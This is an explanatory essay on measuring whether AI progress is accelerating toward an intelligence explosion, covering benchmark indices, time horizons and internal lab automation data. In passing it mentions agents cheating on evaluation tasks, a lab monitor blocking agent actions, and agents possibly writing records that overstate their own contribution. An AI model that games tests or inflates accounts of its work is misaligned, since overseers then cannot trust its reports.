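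 Hospitals and law firms could take thirty years to reorganise around AI while a single laboratory reorganised in one.

Members of both camps later agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should look out for one.

If use lags behind capability, it can keep rising long after capability stops improving. A researcher named Saha told The Decoder that most mathematicians don't realise what AI can already do for them. As they find out, adoption figures will rise even if the models don't improve.

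The lag in adoption can also hide an explosion. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, treats adoption beyond early enthusiasts as a sign of fast progress, because a sufficiently flexible AI could fit itself into a job as a new employee does. But it adds that regulation and entrenched interests could slow adoption without slowing AI development, and that people outside the leading companies may be unable to tell how much AI is speeding up AI research, which it considers the most important question.

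Suppose a company trains a model that is far better at AI research and keeps it for its own staff. The model helps to build a better one within months, and the company keeps that one too. Mathematicians go on using last year's public model, arXiv receives the same number of papers, and surveys of professionals show no change. Rapid public adoption would then be no more likely with an explosion than without one, so the person with the 10 per cent belief should still hold it at 10 per cent after reading every usage report. To learn more, they would need tests of the company's models, including those it has not released.

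## Testing whether capability growth has sped up

Benchmark scores should be a better guide to capability than usage figures, because a benchmark's tasks stay the same while the models change. But a single benchmark is poorly suited to detecting acceleration. While the test is too hard for every model, even large improvements barely move the scores, and once the best models get most of it right, only a few points remain to gain. Benchmarks tend to reach that point within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

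The table follows an imaginary series of models whose ability rises by exactly the same amount each year.

| Year | Ability | Score on an easy test | Score on a hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

Someone who used only one of the tests would reach the wrong conclusion about the pace of progress. On the easy test, they would see a gain of 38 points followed by a gain of 10 and conclude that progress was slowing down, while on the hard test they would see 10 and then 38 and conclude that it had become almost four times as fast.

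Companies also know which benchmarks customers and journalists watch, and they can train their models on problems like the ones in those benchmarks. Scores then rise faster than the models' performance on other tasks.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

The scores in the table come from item response theory, a method that psychologists use to mark human tests. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

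σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty always has a 50 per cent chance of success.

If a question has difficulty 4 and discrimination 1, a model of ability 5 answers it correctly with probability σ(1), or 73 per cent, and a model of ability 3 with probability σ(−1), or 27 per cent. If the discrimination were 2, the probabilities would be 88 and 12 per cent, so the question would separate the two models more clearly.

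In practice researchers know only the scores, so they have to work backwards from them to the other values in the formula. Suppose a model scores 88 per cent on the easy test and 12 per cent on the hard one, and both tests have discrimination 1. The model's ability must be 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's, so the hard test is 4 units harder. If a later model takes only the hard test and scores 50 per cent, its ability equals that test's difficulty, which makes it 2 units more able than the earlier model. It doesn't need to take the easy test, where it would score close to 100 per cent. With many models and benchmarks, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the scores.

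The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to whole benchmarks, using a model's score on a benchmark in place of its chance of answering one question correctly. Epoch AI launched the index in October 2025, after a collaboration with researchers from Google DeepMind. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires each model to have results on at least four. Companies may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. It acknowledges that developers can still optimise for particular benchmarks.

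The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. All other scores can shift when new results arrive, because Epoch estimates them jointly. Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch's data up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead in the September 2026 data. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean very little.

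Epoch treats the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It's hard to see what could establish this. The function σ is a conventional choice, and another S-shaped function might fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. A straight line on the index is also compatible with exponential growth in something else. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. If that relationship holds, a steady gain of 14 points a year means that the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year. A change in the line's slope is more informative, provided that points high on the scale are worth about as much as points lower down.

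### Making the comparison fair

Researchers comparing an old model with a new one should give both the same instructions, tools and budget per task. Suppose last year's model solves 40 per cent of a set of tasks with $1 of computing per task, and 55 per cent with $10. This year's model solves 60 per cent with $10. Comparing the old model's $1 result with the new model's $10 result would show a gain of 20 percentage points, but 15 of those come from spending more. Ideally, researchers would test each model at several budgets, since some new models gain much more from a large budget than old ones do.

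The ECI doesn't fully meet this standard. For example, Epoch's December 2025 data list GPT-5 at a "high" effort setting and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", and models at higher settings generally use more compute before they answer. Part of any rise in the index may therefore come from using more compute per task, which a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips couldn't rely on for long.

Researchers also have to decide which models to count. If they include every release, the many small, cheap models pull the average down, so most count only models that set a new record. The measured trend then depends on how often companies release models. Suppose a company's internal ability grows by 12 points a year. If it releases one model a year, its best public model is on average 6 points behind its best internal model. If it releases one a month, the average lag is half a point. When the company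 switches from yearly to monthly releases, its public record catches up by 5.5 points, so its progress seems to accelerate even though its research has not sped up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) prepared the data in four ways to guard against such effects. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available on each day. The last drew straight lines between records, which removes the false acceleration in the example. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

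### Eight curves and a forecasting contest

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure of capability. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = c + mt | Constant |
| Two lines, for reasoning models and others | A separate c and m for each group | Constant within each group |
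| Line with at most one bend | Slope may change once | Changes once, or never |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = c + t(m + n ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = c + mt + nt² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = c + m(t + s)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising, finite on every date |
| Exponential | y = c + me^(nt) | Multiplies by the same factor each year |
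| Hyperbolic | y = c + m / (T − t) | Becomes infinite at time T |

The hyperbolic curve most closely matches the strongest claims about an explosion. Its height above the baseline c doubles each time the time left until T halves, so it grows without limit as T approaches.

A flexible curve can nearly always get close to past data, so a good fit proves little. The researchers instead compared how well the curves forecast new data. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, used it to predict later scores and measured its errors. They then repeated the process through the whole record, adding one observation each time. They had chosen in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. They also removed observations one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether the top ranking depended on a single AI model.

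They ran this comparison on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must write code to solve. The first three had clearly sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards, but the WeirdML index had not.

Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and to other models gave the best forecasts for those three. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for its successes. Scores made a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and these models then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

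Two straight lines describe a single speed-up rather than an explosion. But on each measure, several curves that keep getting steeper forecast nearly as well as the two lines, so the study shows that progress became faster but not whether it was still becoming faster in 2026. The two lines also had a small advantage, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models had turned out to be important when they chose how to split the data.

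The exception, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

Computers can check answers in coding and mathematics, so companies can use both for reinforcement learning on a huge scale. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. This weakens the index as a measure of general ability, but it matters less for detecting a feedback loop, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. The harder parts of research, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, are less easy to check.

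### The break of 2024

Epoch AI dated the change more precisely in an earlier analysis. It fitted a line with one bend to the best ECI scores and found that progress became 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 per cent that October.

The April 2024 date is a little puzzling, since OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September. The shape of the fitted line probably explains much of this. A line with a bend can't jump, so if scores jumped in September, the line has to bend upwards earlier to reach the new level. The two separate lines in Epoch's latest data cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so this effect can put the bend seven months before the first reasoning models came out.

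Both dates are too early for a feedback loop to be a good explanation of the acceleration. A model released in the spring or autumn of 2024 depends on research from the months and years before, when the best AI assistants were models such as GPT-4. These could draft short pieces of code, which may have saved researchers some time, but to explain a 90 per cent acceleration they would have had to make the whole research process nearly twice as fast. Two years later, when assistants were far stronger, Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their help made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

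Capability growth can roughly double in speed because people find a better method. A later acceleration would prove that AI is improving AI only if it could not be another change of this kind. The earlier speedup isn't evidence against a later intelligence explosion, and reasoning models may eventually make one possible.

Part of the break may also come from changes in the tests. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, just as companies began to train their models for such work. If reasoning improves by a constant 14 points a year and other skills by a constant 6, an index that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight rises by 8 points a year. If newer benchmarks increase that weight to three-quarters, the index rises by 12 points a year, which is 50% faster, even though neither skill is improving any faster than before.

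This could affect both the ECI and the time horizon, because the time horizon also combines very short coding actions with longer tasks, and the best models were moving from the first group to the second during the same period. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. The mathematics index has a similar weakness, since it joins older school-level problems to newer research-level ones. WeirdML is the closest to a fixed set of tasks in Epoch's study, and it's the one measure without an acceleration. A good way to test whether the mix of tasks explains the acceleration would be to run models from 2023 and 2026 on the same tasks and calculate the trend with several different weightings.

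The artefact is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, while GPT-4.5, the last record-setting model of the older type, scored 137.6 two months later. Stretching or squeezing the scale can't reverse that order. The evidence that reasoning models brought a jump is therefore stronger than the evidence that they then improved two or three times as fast, which depends on points at different heights on the scale being comparable.

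### The jump in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, two months after its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which includes internal benchmarks. But outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index put it roughly on the existing trend.

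Todd gives the outside estimate as about 161 but thinks it's slightly too high, because Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's latest trend line passes through 159.5 on the day of the announcement, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of about 157 to 164, so a score of 161 is well within the interval.

A reader of Todd's post pointed out that the outside estimate only converts Anthropic's own numbers to Epoch's scale, so both conclusions rest on the same data. They differ mostly because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while the outside estimate compared it with the best models from any company.

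Anthropic's progress on this public index sped up as it caught up with its competitors. In the data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 on its release in September 2025, about 5 points below the trend for the leading models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above the trend. Anthropic's best public score thus rose by 15.6 points in eight months, or about 22 points a year, compared with 13 a year over the preceding 15 months. The general trend accounts for about 10 of those 15.6 points, and closing the gap accounts for the rest.

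The two indices may also contain different kinds of task. Todd's best guess is that the AECI has more coding and agentic work, and that mathematics has more influence on Epoch's index at the high end. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Claude models do better on software engineering than their overall ECI would suggest, and worse on mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics part of the index and 164 on the software part, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Software skill is probably more relevant than mathematics to a possible feedback loop, so Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely.

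### Measuring a speed-up with two slopes

Anthropic measured the speedup by choosing a date for a break, fitting one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and dividing the second slope by the first. If scores rise by 10 points a year before the break and 20 after, progress has become twice as fast.

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic's slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times. Both calculations include Mythos Preview with the same score.

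The shorter the period after the break, the more a single good model inflates the estimated speed-up. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above that trend. If the break is a year before the model's release, the new slope is 20 points a year, and progress seems 1.3 times as fast. If the break is six months before, the slope is 25 and the factor is 1.7. If it is two months before, the slope is 45 and the factor is 3. Choosing the break date because scores seem to turn upwards there inflates the estimate further.

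Anyone using the method should therefore fix the break date before seeing the new scores, or try every reasonable date and report the whole range. The method also needs several models released after the break. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become roughly twice as fast. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks were analysed.

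### Four explanations for the jump

Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's jump in capability, the simplest of which is chance. One model should barely change the best estimate of a trend, and Anthropic's earlier lag made a big jump more likely. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and scored 155.9 on Epoch's index, 4 points below the trend. This supports chance only weakly, because Opus models are smaller than Mythos. METR's later estimate, which draws on more models and a longer period, is evidence that chance isn't the whole explanation.

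Another possibility is that Anthropic did an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Compute for leading training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, so if Anthropic increased its compute fivefold at once, it made about a year's normal increase in one step. Progress should then have slowed, and it may have. Claude Fable 5 came out two months later and scored only about 1.5 points above the outside estimate for Mythos Preview, compared with the 2.4 points expected from the trend. Errors in either score could easily produce a shortfall that small.

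The third explanation is that AI is acquiring general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes. Once a model can keep a project going for several weeks, it may need little more skill to keep one going for several months, and scores on agentic tests would then rise faster and faster. One reader objected that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can handle a task of several weeks can't necessarily lead a project of several years. If the explanation is right, agentic scores should keep accelerating at every company that trains models for long tasks, including those whose researchers get little help from AI.

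Only the fourth explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster, would mean the start of a feedback loop. It could account for Mythos Preview only if research had gone about three times as fast as before. Todd estimated a speedup of only 1.2 times, and even Anthropic's higher figures implied less than a doubling. The timing doesn't fit either, because researchers made Mythos Preview with the help of earlier, weaker models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

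Todd found chance and a larger training run the most plausible explanations, and that still seems right for spring 2026. But a model produced by ordinary research can still speed up later research, so we can't use evidence about how Anthropic made Mythos Preview to determine how much the model helped make its successors.

### The trend up to autumn 2026

Epoch AI's most recent trend uses data up to 1 September 2026. Since the first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The faster trend is based on 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

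If an intelligence explosion were already affecting these scores, the newer part of that line should be steeper than the older part. A straight line fitted to the records up to GPT-5 rises about 14 points a year, and one fitted from GPT-5 onwards rises about 17. The difference is in the direction an explosion would produce, but it's small enough to be chance, given so few models and scores that are typically uncertain by about 3 points either way. Starting the second line at GPT-5 Pro, two months later, raises its slope to 18, so this calculation, like Anthropic's, is sensitive to the choice of starting point.

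A small forecasting test supports the same conclusion. A straight line fitted to the 11 reasoning records up to March 2026 would have predicted scores of 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 161.1 for Fable 5 in June. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, about two months ahead of the line, and Fable 5 scored 162.5, about five weeks ahead. No model set a new record for the rest of the summer.

Lee gives later scores of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line passes through 165.3 on 3 September and 166.1 on 24 September, so both models scored close to what we would expect from steady progress at the rate of the past two years. These scores did not strengthen the hint of a second acceleration in the spring.

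This doesn't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace. Anthropic could have sped up from behind while the industry's frontier kept advancing at the same rate, and METR also had data on unreleased Anthropic models. If Anthropic maintained that pace after catching up, its public models should soon have pulled away from the line.

Epoch forecasts a score of 168.0 for a record-setting model released on 12 November 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A score of 170 would therefore be unremarkable. A score above 174 would be good evidence that the pace had changed again, and several in a row would be much better evidence than one.

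## Measuring how much AI can do unaided

An AI can score well on every benchmark in an index and still need a person to set up each task, notice when something has gone wrong and choose what to try next. This need for help limits the speed of any feedback loop. Suppose one round of research takes ten days, eight for coding and experiments and two for people to read the results and pick the next experiment. If AI does the eight days' work in one, the round takes three days. If AI does that work instantly, the round still takes two days, so research can go at most five times as fast until AI also takes over the reading and choosing.

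Anthropic seems to be running into this limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck, and they found employees spending time on tools that help them keep track of agents.

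### Ability and permission

What an AI can do alone differs from what people let it do alone. One company might require a person to approve every large training run, even though its agents could manage one without help. Another might let its agents work unsupervised all night on tasks at which they usually fail. The second company's agents would work more unsupervised hours, but the first company would be closer to an intelligence explosion.

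Anthropic's agents have a lot of freedom. The company's monitoring system blocked only about one in 47,000 agent actions in August 2026, and people reviewed about 50 flagged conversations a week, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Those figures don't measure how often the agents finished the tasks they started.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The models may be unable to do these things well, or the company may not let them. Either way the loop has to wait for people, but a manager can drop a rule in an afternoon, while a missing ability requires a better model. Finding out which explanation is right requires testing the models on tasks where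 nobody may help them.

### From task times to a time horizon

METR's best-known measure does this for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time that people typically need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. **Time skilled people.** Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
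2. **Run the AI.** The model gets tools and usually the same instructions as the people. It makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. **Fit a curve.** The chance of success at a task that takes people a time t is modelled as p = σ(b × log₂(h / t)), where σ is the S-shaped function used for benchmark scores. METR chooses h and b to match the results as closely as possible.
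4. **Read off the horizons.** When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve reaches 80 per cent.

The slope b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 0.6 per doubling of task length. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the success rate is 80 per cent for tasks 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours, which is 16 / 2^2.31, or about 3.2 hours.

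The same model would complete 92% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be under five minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of about six hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

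Retrying also raises an agent's success rate only up to a limit. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at every task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 88 per cent of tasks. But with a third of the tasks out of reach, even a hundred attempts would leave it succeeding on only about two-thirds.

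### The trouble with long tasks

Once a model solves nearly all the short tasks, its horizon depends on the few long ones, and measuring how long those take people requires many hours of skilled work. Timing three people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

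The results are correspondingly imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or a little over three and a half doublings. In March, METR (2026) corrected a model-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons much more than older ones. The correction cut some recent estimates by as much as 20%. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

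The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a large systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If people really needed twice as long for every task, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would distort the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, their fast times would make recent horizons too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

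Equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty does rise nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so the distortion is much greater in the older part of METR's chart, when horizons were that short, than in the part from 2026.

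### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of the chart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. A working week is around 40 hours, so progress has been near the top of the range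 Cotra expected.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is very fast, but it would point to an explosion only if it kept shrinking. METR's first chart showed a doubling about every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, and most of the drop from seven months to 3.6 happened before the update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, gives a doubling time of four months for the chart that the update replaced. The drop from 4 to 3.6 is small, and METR changed the tasks at the same time, so it's poor evidence that growth is still speeding up.

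The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own researchers' job, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI researchers face a similar problem when they choose between two plausible explanations for a failed experiment, because no program can check the answer.

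Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. People contribute judgement in the two slow days of the ten-day example, so models with weak judgement would hold back a feedback loop even if their coding were perfect. But one round of tests can't show how long the weakness will last. An evaluation that needed an hour's repair and one that was worthless would both count as "not useful", so models could improve a great deal before the score rose above zero.

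### Success on the companies' own work

METR deliberately chose tasks with clear instructions and, for the time horizon, answers that a program can check. Data from inside AI companies cover the messier work that a feedback loop would have to automate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex inference code (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

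OpenAI had said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These figures don't rule this out, since an agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks can still finish a three-day task occasionally. If its success rate falls with task length roughly as it does in METR's tests, it might finish one in five three-day tasks. People would find such an intern useful only if they could easily tell which of its results were good.

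### Are the benchmark charts wrong?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that figures like OpenAI's undermine the forecasts built on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares models' 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the real one at Google, which Naam takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The horizons projected in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 110 times as long as the real ones at both companies.

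Naam also puts the benchmark horizon of the best AI on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios mean that agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent success on tasks that take people about 12 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks that take about 9 minutes.

This is a serious challenge, and much of it holds up in a rough check against METR's newer results. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two results, 46 per cent success on tasks of two to four hours and 80 per cent at 12 minutes, has a slope of 0.4 and reaches 50 per cent at 2.1 hours. For the benchmark, if METR's working week is a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and the slope is 0.6, as in the earlier example, the 80 per cent horizon is 8 hours.

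| | METR's tasks | OpenAI's tasks | Gap | OpenAI's tasks if 15% are impossible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 40 hours | 2.1 hours | 19 times | 3.3 hours | 12 times |
| 80% horizon | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 40 times | 49 minutes | 10 times |

Naam records three replies from critics. One is that the Epoch index is the wrong measure to convert into a horizon. The index does mix in mathematics and other skills, but this can't explain much of the gap. At about 5 index points per doubling of the horizon, a 33-fold error would require the scores to be about 25 points too high, which is more than the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The table also doesn't use the index and still shows a 40-fold gap at 80 per cent. The reply is stronger against the 26.7-hour figure, which looks too long if METR's own measurement is right.

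The 33-fold gap doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, because it compares OpenAI's real work with a benchmark estimate for OpenAI's own models. Naam's data don't show what happens inside Anthropic, which has not published comparable success rates. But for Anthropic's agents to close a 33-fold gap by being better at everything, they would have to be five doublings ahead of OpenAI's, or about a year and a half at the current pace, and Anthropic's public models have no such lead.

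The reply about impossible tasks is the strongest of the three. Staff sometimes give an agent a job that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the experiment is mistaken. If 15 per cent of tasks are like this, the agent has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If 20 per cent are impossible, even a perfect agent would reach only 80 per cent. The right-hand side of the table shows OpenAI's curve refitted with 15 per cent, an invented figure, of tasks impossible. The 80% gap then shrinks from 40 times to 10 times, while the 50% gap changes much less.

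Some of the remaining gap comes from different ways of timing people. METR describes its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. A researcher who knows the code well might need only 30 minutes, so the same task would count as a 30-minute task if OpenAI timed it by its own staff. The rest of the gap is probably a real weakness in the agents. METR has found that they do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

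Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size for identifying an explosion. If real work improves as fast as the benchmark, a tenfold gap means a model's abilities show up in daily research about a year later than the chart suggests. If real work improves more slowly, the forecasts fail altogether. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain the slow growth, since it shortens the horizon by about the same factor in both months.

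But OpenAI's figures for longer tasks suggest the opposite. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent in the seven months from March to October, which nearly tripled the odds of success. With a slope of 0.6, that is 1.7 doublings of the horizon, or one every four months, about as fast as in METR's chart. With the flatter slope of 0.4, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months.

Agents may have improved quickly at hard tasks while remaining unreliable at easy ones, which would reconcile the two findings. If so, Naam is right that the charts make AI seem far more dependable than it is, but the claim that real-world progress is much slower looks doubtful.

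### Anthropic's index of research automation

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks people hand over to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure what share of the company's total AI research and development Claude performs.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the one for self-driving cars. At level 0, AI takes no part in the work. The scale rises through assistance and collaboration to level 4, where AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. At level 5, AI works with no human involvement.

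To apply the scale, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each kind a level on the scale. By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached level 5.

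A modest improvement in AI could explain why the index rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months. The index counts only work that has reached level 4, much as the adoption figures for mathematicians count only people who have passed their switching points. If many kinds of work were just below level 4 in the spring, a quarter of them could have reached it together. The average level would be a useful addition, because it would also register movement below level 4.

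Another weakness is that Claude is rating work done by Claude, and it might take an agent's confident account of its own work at face value. The February figure provides some reassurance, since a rater that often mistook collaboration for AI-led work should have rated more than 1 per cent of the work as AI-led then too. This argument fails if, by August, agents were writing many more of the records that the rater read and those records gave them too much credit. People could settle this by rating a few hundred of the tasks themselves, without seeing Claude's ratings.

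Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, the effect on the speed of research could be small. If that work used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now takes none, the other 74 per cent still has to be done, and research goes about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup would be larger if AI also helped with the rest, and smaller if people spent time supervising the AI.

### When people delegate differently

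Both companies' figures can change without any change in the models. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of inference coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of what staff delegate and inference code the rest, the overall success rate is 36 per cent. If staff then delegate more monitoring and keep more of the difficult code for themselves, until monitoring makes up three-fifths, the overall rate rises to 57 per cent.

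The success rate can also fall while AI takes over more of the work. If researchers delegate half of their tasks and agents complete 46 per cent of those, AI completes 23 per cent of all tasks. If the researchers then delegate 80 per cent, including harder tasks, and the success rate drops to 40 per cent, AI completes 32 per cent of all tasks. This could explain part of the slow growth that Naam found if, as the agents improved, OpenAI's staff gave them harder tasks of the same length.

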